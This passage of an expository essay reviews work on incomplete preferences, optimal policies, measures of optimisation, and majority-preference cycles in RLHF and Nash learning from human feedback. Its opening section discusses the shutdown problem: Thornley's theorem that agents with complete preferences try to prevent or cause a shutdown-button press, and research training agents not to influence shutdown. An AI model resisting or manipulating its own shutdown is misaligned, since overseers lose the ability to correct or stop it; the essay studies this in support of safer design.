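The dispute matters in practice because Thornley has proposed using incomplete preferences to make artificial agents safe to shut down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) sets out in detail a theorem that Thornley proved in 2024. The theorem concerns an agent with a shutdown button that someone may press. The agent can leave the button alone, use resources to make a press less likely, or cause a press. Under six assumptions, the agent reliably tries to prevent a press if it prefers what it would get with the button unpressed, and reliably tries to cause one if it prefers what it would get with the button pressed.

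An agent with complete preferences would be certain to leave the button alone only if it were exactly indifferent between the two prospects, and the smallest change to either would end that indifference, whereas incomparability survives small changes. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, therefore proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories (complete courses of events up to shutdown) of the same length. He proves that this condition, together with others, leads an agent to maximise expected utility while ignoring the probabilities of the different lengths.

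Suppose an agent collects 3 coins if it shuts down early and 5 if it shuts down late, each with a chance of 50%. For half a coin, it can raise the chance of a late shutdown to 90%. An agent that maximises the expected number of coins pays, because

$$0.1 \times 2.5 + 0.9 \times 4.5 = 4.3 > 4 = 0.5 \times 3 + 0.5 \times 5.$$

An agent of the kind Thornley describes compares early shutdowns only with early shutdowns, and late only with late. Paying would leave it with 2.5 coins instead of 3 if shutdown is early, and 4.5 instead of 5 if it is late, so it does not pay. For any given shutdown time, it still prefers more coins to fewer, which is meant to keep it useful.

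This would fail if the agent completed its preferences in the way David and John do. In the comments on Petersen's article, Wentworth worried that the part of the agent that cares about early shutdowns might make a deal with the part that cares about late ones. The agent would then sometimes cause the shutdown button to be pressed and sometimes prevent it. Petersen agreed that incomplete preferences alone are not enough to prevent this, and pointed to further conditions in Thornley's proposal on how the agent chooses between uncertain prospects.

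Researchers have begun to test whether they can train such agents. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, Thornley and colleagues (2025) used a reward that shrinks when an agent keeps choosing trajectories of the same length. In simple grid worlds, their agents learned to vary the length at random while pursuing their goal effectively at each length. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the method to other agents, including two language models. They report that the mean probability of influencing shutdown fell from 0.62 to 0.30 in a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 in a Llama model. These averages do not show whether the missing preferences would survive a long series of choices, which is what Wentworth and Petersen disagree about.

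Thorstad doubts that the case for such methods is strong enough to justify what he considers a high "safety tax" in lost performance. He argues that the existing theorems and experiments do not show that it would be hard to shut down an agent about to cause a catastrophe. The coin example suggests how a safety tax might arise. If a breakdown also counts as an early end to the trajectory, the agent will not pay half a coin to avoid one.

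### A complete preference with no optimal policy

A total preorder protects the company in the two-step tree, where it always knows what each choice will lead to. When chance affects what happens between the steps, a total preorder is no longer enough. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup, 2024) studies an agent that acts a fixed number of times and observes something after each action, with finitely many possible actions and observations. A policy gives the agent an action, or a random choice of actions, for every possible history of actions and observations so far. The agent has preferences over lotteries whose outcomes are complete histories.

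A policy is optimal in this sense if it is best from every history that can arise, not only from the start. An agent following such a policy never has a reason to abandon it partway through.

Their Proposition 14 gives a total preorder for which no policy is optimal. The example has two steps. At each step the agent presses a lever or leaves it alone, and then a fair coin lands heads or tails. The agent ranks lotteries by the expected number of presses. It wants as many presses as possible if the lottery guarantees a history that begins with leaving the lever alone and seeing heads, and as few as possible otherwise.

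At the start, no policy can guarantee heads, so the agent's best policy is never to press. Planning to press after leaving the lever alone and seeing heads would give an expected 0.5 presses, which is worse than none. But once the agent has left the lever alone and seen heads, heads is guaranteed and pressing is better. The policy that was best at the start is therefore not best after heads, even though the preference is complete and transitive, since it ranks every lottery by a number.

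The conflict arises because mixing can reverse the agent's preferences. It prefers the history "leave, heads, press" to "leave, heads, leave". If it faces even a small chance of a history that begins differently and contains no presses, its preference between the two resulting lotteries is the other way round. Colaço Carr and colleagues rule this out with a condition they call consistency. For any lotteries $p$, $q$ and $r$, and any $\alpha$ strictly between 0 and 1,

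$$p \succsim q \quad \text{implies} \quad \alpha p + (1-\alpha) r \succsim \alpha q + (1-\alpha) r.$$

This condition is one half of the independence axiom. It allows mixing to turn a strict preference into a tie, which the full axiom forbids, but it does not allow mixing to reverse the preference.

Their Theorem 15 shows that if the preference over the lotteries that can arise is a total preorder and satisfies consistency, a deterministic optimal policy exists. Building the policy backwards shows why. Suppose the agent already has a best continuation for every history one step longer than the current one. Each action available now leads to a lottery over those longer histories. By consistency, replacing any one continuation with the best one cannot make the lottery worse, and by transitivity, neither can replacing them all one after another. Completeness then guarantees that at least one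 of the finitely many actions is at least as good as all the others, and by consistency no random mixture of actions can beat it.

The theorem also implies that a policy is optimal if, at every history that can arise, no single action followed by a return to the policy would be better than following the policy throughout. When rewards express the preference, this condition amounts to the Bellman equations, which reinforcement learning researchers use to find optimal policies.

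An agent that remembers only some features of its history, such as the last few observations, may still be unable to follow any optimal policy. Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that, under the same conditions, such an agent can behave optimally exactly when histories of equal length that look the same to it always have an optimal action in common. If the only optimal action is to turn left after one history and right after another, an agent that can't tell them apart will make the wrong turn after one of them.

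### Goals that no reward function expresses

In reinforcement learning, designers usually state an agent's goal as a reward function, which assigns a number to each history as it unfolds. The agent tries to maximise the expected total. By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, a reward function can express a preference over lotteries only if the preference satisfies full independence and a form of continuity. Theorem 15 requires neither, so some goals that no reward function can express still have optimal policies. Colaço Carr and colleagues give two examples.

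The first concerns unacceptable risk. Suppose the delivery company regards a fatal crash as unacceptable, so it prefers any policy with no chance of a crash to any policy with some chance. Among policies with no chance of a crash, it maximises expected profit. Among policies with some chance, it minimises that chance and ignores profit.

This preference is complete and satisfies consistency. Suppose two safe policies, one more profitable than the other, are each mixed in equal shares with the same risky policy. Both mixtures carry the same chance of a crash, so the company is indifferent between them. But any reward function that ranks the more profitable policy higher would also rank its mixture higher, by half as much. So no reward function expresses the company's goal.

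The example also shows why it matters that an optimal policy must be best from every history. Suppose the company cannot avoid a small chance of a crash in the morning but faces no danger in the afternoon. Judged from the start of the day, a policy that wastes the afternoon is as good as one that uses it well, because both have the same chance of a crash. But the wasteful policy is not optimal, because once the morning has passed safely, the company prefers more profit to less.

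In the second example, the company maximises expected speed and uses expected safety only to break ties. Preferences like this violate continuity. If outcomes are scored as (speed, safety), then (0, 0) is worse than (0, 1), but any mixture of (0, 0) and (1, 0) that gives (1, 0) a positive probability, however small, is better than (0, 1). No mixture of the two is therefore exactly as good as (0, 1), whereas under a reward function one would be. Such preferences are called non-Archimedean. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that safe AI systems need both non-Archimedean and incomplete preferences.

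No reward function expresses these goals, in the sense that none ranks every possible lottery as the company does. But a reward function can still lead the company to the right policy in a particular environment. If there are finitely many histories and actions, the company could reward speed and add a small enough bonus for safety, or reward profit and subtract a large enough penalty for a crash. In either case, a policy that maximises the expected total is optimal for the original goal.

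The environment determines how small the bonus or how large the penalty has to be. If the company can avoid a one-in-a-thousand chance of a crash by giving up one unit of profit, the penalty must exceed 1,000 units. If it later finds it can avoid a one-in-a-million chance by giving up one unit, it will take the risk under a penalty of 2,000 units, but would not under its original preference.

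## Can progress be measured without comparing every pair of outcomes?

An agent with an optimal policy chooses from the top of an ordering. Optimising can also mean moving up an ordering, but the ordering alone does not show how far a process has moved. Most later work starts from one proposal, which adds a count of the possible outcomes to the ordering.

### Counting the outcomes that are at least as good

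Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, measures how small a target a process has hit. Take the share of all possible outcomes that rank at least as high as the outcome $x$ that the process reached. The score is the negative base-2 logarithm of that share:

$$-\log_2 \frac{\text{number of outcomes } y \text{ with } y \succsim x}{\text{number of all outcomes}}.$$

Progress is measured in bits, and each extra bit halves the share of outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved. Among eight outcomes without ties, the worst scores 0 bits, the second best scores 2 and the best scores 3.

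A plain count treats all outcomes as equally likely. Yudkowsky allows other ways of weighting them, and in 2023 Alex Altair, who works on the theory of agents, built this into the definition with a prior probability $p(y)$ for each state $y$:

$$\Omega(x) = -\log_2 \sum_{y \succsim x} p(y).$$

Progress from $x$ to $y$ is then $\Omega(y) - \Omega(x)$. If the ordering is a total preorder and every state has a positive probability, this difference is positive exactly when $y$ is strictly preferred to $x$. Progress is also additive, so progress over a week is the sum of each day's progress.

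The prior describes what one would expect if nothing were optimising. Altair imagines probes landing on a planet hidden by cloud and rolling to the bottoms of craters. This would surprise someone who expected each probe to stay where it landed, but not someone with a map of the craters. The same final position therefore scores many bits under the first person's prior and few under the second's.

The measure doesn't need a best state. Suppose a counter climbs through the whole numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the prior gives the number $n$ a probability of $2^{-n}$. The numbers from $n$ upwards have a total probability of $2^{-(n-1)}$, so $n$ scores $n-1$ bits, and the counter gains one bit at every step for ever. The sum in the definition is always finite because the probabilities add up to 1. (They could not do so if infinitely many numbers were all equally likely, so here a plain count is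 not available.)

Altair requires a total preorder. For every state other than the one reached, we have to know whether to credit the process with doing better than that state, and we can't know this when the two can't be compared.

### Three coins without an exchange rate

Suppose a process sets three coins, heads is better than tails on each, and the prior treats the coins as fair and independent. The process ends at HHT. Altair ranks results like this by the number of heads. If nobody has decided how the coins trade off against each other, only the Pareto order is available, and it leaves HHT incomparable with HTH, THH and TTH. One can then count either the states at least as good as HHT or all the states that are not worse than it, including those three.

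| Ordering and rule | States counted | Share | Score of HHT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of heads | HHH, HHT, HTH, THH | 4/8 | 1 bit |
| Pareto order, states at least as good | HHH, HHT | 2/8 | 2 bits |
| Pareto order, states not worse | HHH, HHT, HTH, THH, TTH | 5/8 | about 0.68 bits |

(The Pareto figures are the present author's own calculation, as are the other figures for coins without an exchange rate below.)

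Every completion of the Pareto order gives HHT a score from 0.68 to 2 bits, depending on how it ranks HHT against the three states that the Pareto order leaves incomparable to it. Someone who cares most about the first coin, then the second, then the third ranks HHT above all three states and gives it 2 bits, while someone with the opposite priorities ranks it below all three and gives it 0.68.

The gap grows with the number of criteria. Suppose a process sets ten coins, where each coin is a separate criterion and heads is better than tails, and gets five heads. The result scores 5 bits if we count only the states that are at least as good, and about 0.04 bits if we count every state that is not worse. If we instead rank states by their number of heads, it scores 0.68 bits.

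A single measurement doesn't require a complete ordering. To score HHT, we have to compare it with the seven other states, but we don't have to know whether HTT is better than TTH. The two rules give a state the same score if it is comparable with every state that has a positive prior probability. But to have an unambiguous score for each state a process might reach, we need every pair of states to be comparable.

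Physicists face a similar gap when they define entropy. Lieb and Yngvason (2013), in *The entropy concept for non-equilibrium states*, order states by whether one can be turned into another with no effect on the surroundings except possibly raising or lowering a weight. If the relevant states are all comparable, a few further conditions determine entropy up to a choice of scale. Lieb and Yngvason do not expect non-equilibrium states to be comparable in this way, and they find a range of possible entropies for them between two extremes, $S_-$ and $S_+$. The extremes coincide exactly when all the states are comparable. According to *Entropy Meters and the Entropy of Non-extensive Systems* (2014), such comparability is highly implausible outside special cases.

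### Rarity as an exchange rate

Both rules for the coins respect the Pareto order, since by transitivity a better state always gets a higher score. But each also gives numbers to states that the order does not compare. Picking one rule and keeping to it therefore does not solve the problem, because it completes the order without anyone having made the missing judgements.

Suppose the third coin lands heads only one time in eight. If we count only states at least as good, HHT scores 2 bits and TTH scores 3, so moving from HHT to TTH is one bit of progress. If we count all states that are not worse, HHT scores about 1.54 bits and TTH about 0.36, so the same move is a decline, even with the same preferences. TTH scores higher under the first rule because heads on the third coin is rare, which is a poor guide to how much it is worth.

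Reporting several numbers is one way to avoid inventing an exchange rate. Each number is given by a monotone, a function that never falls when a state improves. *The classification of preordered spaces in terms of monotones* (Hack, Braun and Gottwald, 2022) classifies preorders by which monotones they admit and how many. For the coins, one monotone per coin is enough to recover the whole Pareto order. With fair coins, HHT scores 1, 1 and 0 bits. A process that moves from HHT to TTH loses one bit on each of the first two coins and gains one on the third, and these changes are not combined into a total.

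Some readers object to relying on a prior even when the ordering is total. In the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), by Matt MacDermott and a co-author, one reader objected that if you knew everything, nothing would count as an optimiser. Altair replied that the bits measure how much optimisation is happening but don't define it. He defines optimisation as a system's state moving up an ordering, which involves no prior. Another reader imagined two buttons, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. The buttons are equally easy to press, but their scores are vastly different. I don't think this refutes the measure, but it shows that the score reflects how unusual a result is, not how hard it was to bring about. The same reader thought choosing the prior was most of the problem, because you must already know that a taco is less likely to turn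 up in a desert than in Berkeley.

### Adding up a trajectory

A 2024 critique from the research programme AI Safety Camp raises the question of what it means for one process to optimise more than another when we have only an ordering. We can compare the states they reach at a fixed time, but someone has to choose that time, and there may be no natural choice if the processes never end.

Using the whole trajectory is no easier, because ranks cannot be meaningfully added or averaged. Suppose there are five equally likely states, ranked from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). One process passes through states 1, 5 and 1, and another stays in state 3 for three steps. Their rank numbers add up to 7 and 9, but relabelling the best state 50 preserves the ordering and reverses the result. Altair's bits don't depend on the labels, but they also reverse the original result, giving the first process about 2.32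 bits in total and the steady one about 2.21.

An ordering does let us identify a particular position in the ranking, such as the worst, median or best state visited. Judging by the worst state favours the steady process, while judging by the best favours the other. Requiring instead that no step make things worse would exclude processes that go through a temporary setback to reach a larger gain, and these are among the processes we most want to call optimisers.

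Altair responded that one should never add up a trajectory, because only the final state matters. If someone values having been through an earlier state, her memory of it is part of the final state, so the ordering can take it into account. This removes the need for a sum but requires a much more detailed target variable, and it still leaves open which state counts as final.

Progress is harder to measure when outcomes depend on chance. The critique compares an agent that reaches the best or the third-best state with equal probability and an agent that reaches the second-best state 99% of the time and the fourth-best otherwise. Neither lottery stochastically dominates the other, so the ordering alone doesn't determine which agent does better. Averaging Altair's bits ranks the two agents, but the ranking depends on the prior. With eight equally likely states, the first agent averages about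 2.21 bits and the second 1.99. If the best state has a prior probability of 1/4, the second best almost none and the third best 1/4, the first agent averages about 1.5 bits and the second still about 1.99.

Once we average bits or sum them over time, they function as rewards. According to the critique, a purely ordinal notion of optimisation may be of little use, since realistic environments are uncertain and require us to use numbers again. Altair agrees, in the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, that an agent needs a utility function to choose between uncertain prospects, but he holds that many optimisers never make such choices. Gradient descent, which adjusts a model's parameters step by step to reduce its error, just follows the slope downwards. His view seems right for describing what such a process did on one occasion, but it is less helpful for choosing between two unreliable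 processes.

### Measures that use utility

MacDermott and his co-author wanted a measure that takes account of how much better one outcome is than another. They thought reaching the second best of three outcomes should count for more if it is nearly as good as the best than if it is barely better than the worst. Their first attempt measured utility from the worst outcome and took the share of expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one reached. This score depends on the worst outcome, even if that outcome cannot happen. Adding a terrible outcome with zero probability makes the differences between the other outcomes negligible compared with their distance from the worst, so their scores approach Yudkowsky's and barely depend on the utilities.

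They then listed what a good measure should do. It compares the probabilities of outcomes under an action with the default probabilities, which describe what happens without the action, and it should meet six formal conditions:

- It changes continuously with the probabilities and the utilities.
- Multiplying all utilities by a positive number makes no difference.
- Adding a constant to all utilities makes no difference.
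- It is zero if the action leaves expected utility unchanged.
- It is higher for an action with higher expected utility.
- If an action is a random mixture of two others, its score is the corresponding average of their scores.

They also informally required that the measure be interesting and not behave strangely. In particular, it should offer more than expected utility does.

The six formal conditions leave almost no choice of measure. The condition on mixtures makes the measure an average of scores for individual outcomes. The condition on higher expected utility requires these averages to rank all lotteries as expected utility does, so by the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem the scores are the original utilities with a new zero and unit. The default fixes the zero, which leaves only the unit to choose. One option is to divide the gain in expected utility by the difference between the best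 and worst utilities. MacDermott and his co-author present the result as only moderately strong evidence against the whole set of conditions, because an ingenious choice of unit might still prove interesting.

Yudkowsky's measure avoids the conflict between the six conditions by failing three of them. First, it can give a higher score to an action with lower expected utility. Suppose three outcomes have utilities 0, 3 and 4 and are equally likely by default. An action that guarantees the middle outcome has an expected utility of 3 and scores about 0.58 bits. An action that leads to the worst or best outcome with equal probability has an expected utility of 2 but scores about 0.79 bits on average. Second, the measure is not continuous, because an outcome's score drops abruptly when another outcome's utility rises to equal its own. Third, an action that leaves the default probabilities unchanged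 still gets a positive score, which averages about 0.72 bits in this example.

Scott Garrabrant, another researcher in the field, suggested giving up the condition on mixtures. His idea is to credit an action with the smallest disturbance to the default that would have achieved at least as good a result. If $p$ is the default distribution and $p_a$ the distribution under the action, the credit for an improvement is

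$$\min_{p' \succsim p_a} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, p'), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, p') = \sum_x p(x)\log_2\frac{p(x)}{p'(x)},$$

where the minimum runs over distributions $p'$ with at least as much expected utility as $p_a$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two distributions are. If the delivery company also repaints its vans, which affects nothing it cares about, it gets no credit for the paint. When an action makes things worse, the measure is negative, and its size is the smallest disturbance that would restore expected utility to the default level.

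For example, raising the chance of success from 50% to 80% scores about 0.32 bits when success and failure are the only outcomes. Guaranteeing success scores infinitely many bits, because the divergence is infinite when $p'$ rules out an outcome that was possible by default. This is odd for a measure of progress, though replacing the divergence with another notion of disturbance could fix it.

Garrabrant's measure satisfies the other five formal conditions but doesn't give each outcome its own score. It also needs more comparisons than Altair's because it uses a complete ordering of lotteries. One could apply the formulas to an incomplete preference by replacing higher expected utility with "at least as good". But if an action's result were incomparable with the default, matching the action and undoing it would each take a positive disturbance, so the action would count as both progress and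 decline.

### Does every process climb some ordering?

All these measures take the ordering as given. If any ordering is allowed, an observer can watch a process and then rank each state above the ones before it. The process has climbed that ordering perfectly, and its last state, alone at the top, gets the highest possible score. (A path that returns to an earlier state cannot be a strict climb, but the last state can still be put on top.) By this reasoning, a coin flipped 20 times that lands in some random-looking pattern has achieved 20 bits of optimisation. *Defining optimization*, a wiki page on the search for a formal definition, does not treat this as a serious threat, but says that a good definition has to deal with it.

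Yudkowsky's answer was to take into account how long the ordering takes to describe. Supposing that a mind wanted a certain result is worthwhile only if describing its goals and abilities, plus whatever they leave unexplained, takes less space than describing the events directly. A random-looking string fails this test, because specifying that a mind wanted exactly that string takes as long as writing it out.

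Altair makes a similar argument with probabilities in *Draft: Detecting optimization*. Suppose one coin in 10,000 always lands heads and the rest are fair. A fair coin lands heads 20 times in a row only once in $2^{20}$, or about a million, attempts, so after 20 heads the coin is about 105 times as likely to be rigged as fair. Now suppose instead that one coin in 10,000 is rigged to produce some fixed sequence of 20 results, with every sequence equally common. Only about one in a million of these rigged coins produces any given sequence, which is also a fair coin's chance of producing it. The odds therefore stay at about 10,000 to one in favour of a fair coin, whatever comes up.

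Altair uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object, to decide which orderings deserve a higher prior probability. A sequence of heads and tails that spells out the binary digits of π looks random but has a short program, so it needs an explanation. An optimiser that contains a representation of its goal must also fit that representation into a small part of the world, which favours goals with short descriptions. Kolmogorov complexity cannot be computed in general, so in practice one would look for other evidence, such as whether the process reaches similar results from different starting points.

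A high score is not always evidence of an optimiser, even when the ordering is simple. Chance would do at least as well as a 10-bit result only once in 1,024 attempts. But a commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out that if any optimiser in the area would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence that none was at work. The strength of the evidence depends on how likely the actual result is with and without an optimiser, not only on how rarely chance does at least as well.

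Another remedy is to restrict what the ordering can depend on. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) measures how much better one can predict a system's behaviour by supposing that it pursues a goal than by guessing at random. In the paper's example, a mouse sees cheese on the left or the right and walks towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction that assumes the mouse wants cheese beats random guessing by 0.19 in natural-logarithm units, against a maximum of 0.69 for a mouse that always walks towards the cheese. If the goal can depend only on whether the mouse gets the cheese, the only candidates, apart from differences of scale, are wanting it, wanting to avoid it and not caring, so an observer cannot invent a preference for the exact steps the mouse took.

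This protection depends on the choice of target variable. If the goal can concern the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, so MacDermott and colleagues see little point in measuring how strongly a language model pursues the text it outputs. Even if goals are restricted to outcomes, the score depends on which goals are considered. When they enlarged the goal area in a small grid world, optimal behaviour scored lower on the true goal, because reaching a larger area is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach it. But when they searched over possible goals, the score stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares, and the narrower goal of reaching only those squares fitted its behaviour better. A system may also get a low score because it strongly pursues something that nobody included among the variables.

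## What can be done when preferences run in a circle?

A process that moves only to better states can still return to where it started if the preferences behind it form a cycle. Majority voting can produce a cycle even when every voter's own ranking is transitive. Suppose the delivery company's three managers have to pick one of three sites for a depot:

| Manager | First choice | Second | Third |
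|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Managers 1 and 3 prefer A to B, managers 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and managers 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each site loses to another by two votes to one, so no site is undominated. According to *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026), Ramon Llull noticed this problem in thirteenth-century church elections, and the Marquis de Condorcet later formalised it.

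A site that beat each of the others in a majority vote would be a Condorcet winner. It would be the best option under the majority's preference, even if there were cycles among the other sites.

### Keeping several winners

One remedy is to accept a set of options instead of a single one. We assume finitely many options and no tied votes. The top cycle is the smallest non-empty set whose members all beat every option outside it. An option belongs to it exactly when a chain of wins leads from that option to every other. If there is a Condorcet winner, it is the only member, but here all three sites belong.

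The top cycle can even include an option that everyone ranks below another. Suppose every manager ranks a fourth site, D, immediately below C. Managers 2 and 3 then prefer D to A, so D beats A. Because A beats B and B beats C, D belongs to the top cycle, although all three managers prefer C to D.

The uncovered set excludes D. One option covers another if it beats that option and also beats everything that option beats. C covers D because it beats both D and A, the only site that D beats. Covering is transitive. If $x$ covers $y$ and $y$ covers $z$, then $y$ beats $z$ and everything that $z$ beats, and $x$ beats everything that $y$ beats, so $x$ covers $z$. Nothing covers itself, so covering is a strict partial order, and every non-empty finite set has an uncovered member.

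This guarantee comes from ignoring most of the majority results. The managers' votes decide all six pairs among the four sites, but covering keeps only the result that C is better than D. The company still has to choose among A, B and C, and the uncovered set, like the top cycle, ignores the size of each majority.

Both remedies also violate alpha, the condition that an option permitted in a set is still permitted when other options are removed. They permit A when all three sites are available, but not when only A and C are. Any rule that follows the majority in every pair and always permits at least one site will violate alpha too. Whichever site it permits from the three loses to another site, so the rule must reject it when only those two are available.

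### Drawing lots

Germain Kreweras in 1965 and Peter Fishburn in 1984 independently proposed choosing by lottery, as Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015) recount in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*. Let the margin $m(x,y)$ be the share of voters who prefer $x$ to $y$ minus the share who prefer $y$ to $x$. If $p$ and $q$ are lotteries over the options, the expected margin of $p$ over $q$ is

$$M(p,q) = \sum_{x,y} p(x)\,q(y)\,m(x,y).$$

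A maximal lottery is a lottery $p$ with $M(p,q) \ge 0$ for every lottery $q$. Checking $p$ against each single option is enough, because its margin over a lottery is a weighted average of its margins over the options in that lottery.

Such a lottery always exists when there are finitely many options. The proof uses a game in which two players each pick an option in secret, and the second pays the first the margin of the first player's option over the second's. (If the margin is negative, the first pays the second.) By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, the game has a value $v$. The first player can choose a lottery that gives her at least $v$ on average whatever the second does, and the second can choose one that limits her average loss to at most $v$ whatever the first does. The two players are in identical positions, so $v$ is 0, and the first player's lottery is maximal.

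For example, suppose ten people compare A with B, another ten compare B with C, and another ten compare C with A. A beats B by six votes to four, B beats C by seven to three, and C beats A by eight to two. The margins are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. If the lottery gives the three sites probabilities $a$, $b$ and $c$, breaking even against A requires $0.6c = 0.2b$, and breaking even against B requires $0.2a = 0.4c$. So $b = 3c$ and $a = 2c$, and since the probabilities add up to 1,

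$$a = \tfrac13, \qquad b = \tfrac12, \qquad c = \tfrac16.$$

The expected margins over the three sites are then

$$\text{over A: } \tfrac12(-0.2) + \tfrac16(0.6) = 0,$$
$$\text{over B: } \tfrac13(0.2) + \tfrac16(-0.4) = 0,$$
$$\text{over C: } \tfrac13(-0.6) + \tfrac12(0.4) = 0.$$

Each site's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. B gets the highest probability because the margin between C and A is the largest.

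A single group of voters with transitive rankings could not produce these margins. Each ranking agrees with at most two of the three steps round the cycle, so the margins can sum to at most 1, and here they sum to 1.2. But the lottery depends only on the ratios between the margins. If three voters rank the sites A, B, C, five rank them B, C, A, and four rank them C, A, B, the margins are two, four and six votes out of twelve, which give the same lottery.

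Brandl and colleagues give a reason to prefer this lottery to other ways of breaking a cycle. They require two kinds of consistency. First, if two separate groups would both choose some lottery, the combined group should choose it too. Second, adding variants of one option should not change the probability of any other option, and the variants should split their combined probability as they would if the group were choosing only among them. No rule that avoids lotteries satisfies both conditions. When lotteries are allowed, only the rule that selects maximal lotteries does, given some background conditions such as continuity. Their proof treats an electorate as a set of proportions, and *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) extends the result to finite numbers of voters.

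Maximal lotteries also satisfy alpha if we apply it to lotteries instead of sites. If C becomes unavailable, so does any lottery that might select C, and alpha applies only to lotteries that are still feasible.

The lottery is unbeaten only until the draw. If the draw selects A, eight people in ten would rather have C, so the company has to commit in advance to accepting the result. Brandl and colleagues concede that a lottery would be highly controversial in a presidential election, and suggest it for frequent, minor decisions such as where colleagues have lunch. The lottery involves chance only when there is no strict Condorcet winner, because a strict Condorcet winner gets probability 1.

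### Why the cycle remains

The majority's preference extends to lotteries if we count $p$ as better than $q$ whenever $M(p,q)$ is positive. This preference is still cyclic, because choosing A, B or C for certain is also a lottery. A maximal lottery exists because the feasible set contains every mixture of the sites. If the company may choose only among the sites, it again has no undominated option. Acyclicity is needed only to guarantee an undominated option in every finite set, and the set of all lotteries, which is infinite, has one without it.

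In this example, the maximal lottery ties with every site and therefore with every mixture of them. C is better than A but the maximal lottery is not, so the NM-property, which requires every dominated option to be worse than some undominated one, fails. A company that moves only to strictly better lotteries could go from A to C to B and back to A for ever. It would never reach the maximal lottery, because moving there is never an improvement.

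### Training language models on pairwise judgements

Developers of language models face a similar problem when they train on human judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses to a prompt, and the developer fits a reward model that gives each response $y$ a score $r(y)$. The usual Bradley–Terry model predicts that a person prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability

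$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(y'))}}.$$

The developer then trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses. Scoring the responses to a prompt always puts them in a total preorder. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) show in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that a reward model can represent the majority's preferences if and only if those preferences contain no Condorcet cycle.

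Training still produces a ranking when preferences form a cycle. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that, with unlimited data and a fully flexible reward model, the scores rank responses by how often they would beat a response drawn at random from those used for comparison. This is the Borda rule from voting theory. If the three depot sites are the responses, all three are drawn equally often, and a comparison of a response with itself counts as half a win, then B and C each win about 53% of the time and A about 43%. A comes last even though it beats B.

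The ranking also depends on how often each response is drawn. C scores highest if half the draws are A and the other two responses share the rest equally. B scores highest if half the draws are C instead, and A scores highest if 80% are B. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) criticises RLHF for this sensitivity to which comparisons are in the data.

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, proposed training without a reward score. They fit a preference model, which takes two responses and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. They then look for a policy, here a probability distribution over responses to each prompt, that does as well as possible against its strongest rival:

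$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

No other policy beats $\pi^*$ more than half the time. Halpern and colleagues point out that, for a single prompt, $\pi^*$ is a maximal lottery over the responses. In practice, the objective also includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which makes the solution unique. One version of the training algorithm, Nash-MD, repeatedly compares the current model's responses with those of a mixture of the current and reference models, and makes the winning responses more likely.

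Like the policies discussed earlier that are optimal without any reward function, $\pi^*$ is defined directly from preferences. It also changes gradually as preferences change. In the depot example with equal draws, B and C tie for the highest reward, so one more vote for either could switch a fully optimised model from always giving one to always giving the other, but it would change the maximal lottery only slightly. Munos and colleagues give another example of this.

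### Do these methods do better?

Munos and colleagues trained models to summarise text and had another language model, PaLM 2 Large, compare the summaries. PaLM 2 Large preferred the best Nash-MD model's summaries to the RLHF model's 59.8% of the time. This figure ranged from 28.4% to 59.8% across six settings of the mixture that the Nash-MD model trained against. Munos and colleagues warn that the comparison is not entirely fair, because the two methods learned from different kinds of model, and say they did not aim to show that either method is superior.

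Cycles do not explain the result either. The best Nash-MD model beat each of the other 13 models, so it was a Condorcet winner. There was a cycle lower down, in which the RLHF model beat a model trained by self-play, which beat another Nash-MD model, which beat the RLHF model. But the last two wins were each by 50.1% to 49.9%, which could easily be noise.

The methods can give different results even without a cycle. In a simulation in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two people rank three responses in the order R, G, B, and three people rank them B, R, G. B is the Condorcet winner, but RLHF gives nearly all the probability to R, while a method based on maximal lotteries gives nearly all of it to B. R does better on average because everyone prefers it to G. Whether RLHF's choice of R is a fault depends on what the developer wants, since R is nobody's last choice and B is the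 last choice of two people in five.

One theoretical argument for the maximal lottery is that it minimises the worst-case loss of average welfare, up to lower-order terms, among rules that use only anonymous pairwise votes. This holds if each person's own choices follow a Bradley–Terry model. Halpern and colleagues report a similar guarantee with the penalty included. But a developer can't use a worst-case guarantee to predict how much she would gain on ordinary prompts, which depends partly on how common cycles are.

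### How common are cycles?

Liu and colleagues prove that cycles are almost certain when at least three people rank a large number of responses. They assume that each person's ranking comes at random from a distribution that may favour some rankings over others. If the distribution favours no ranking too strongly, the chance of a Condorcet winner also tends to zero as the number of responses $n$ grows, roughly like $1/\sqrt{n}$ for three people. These results depend on the assumed distribution, so they are not evidence of how often real judgements form cycles.

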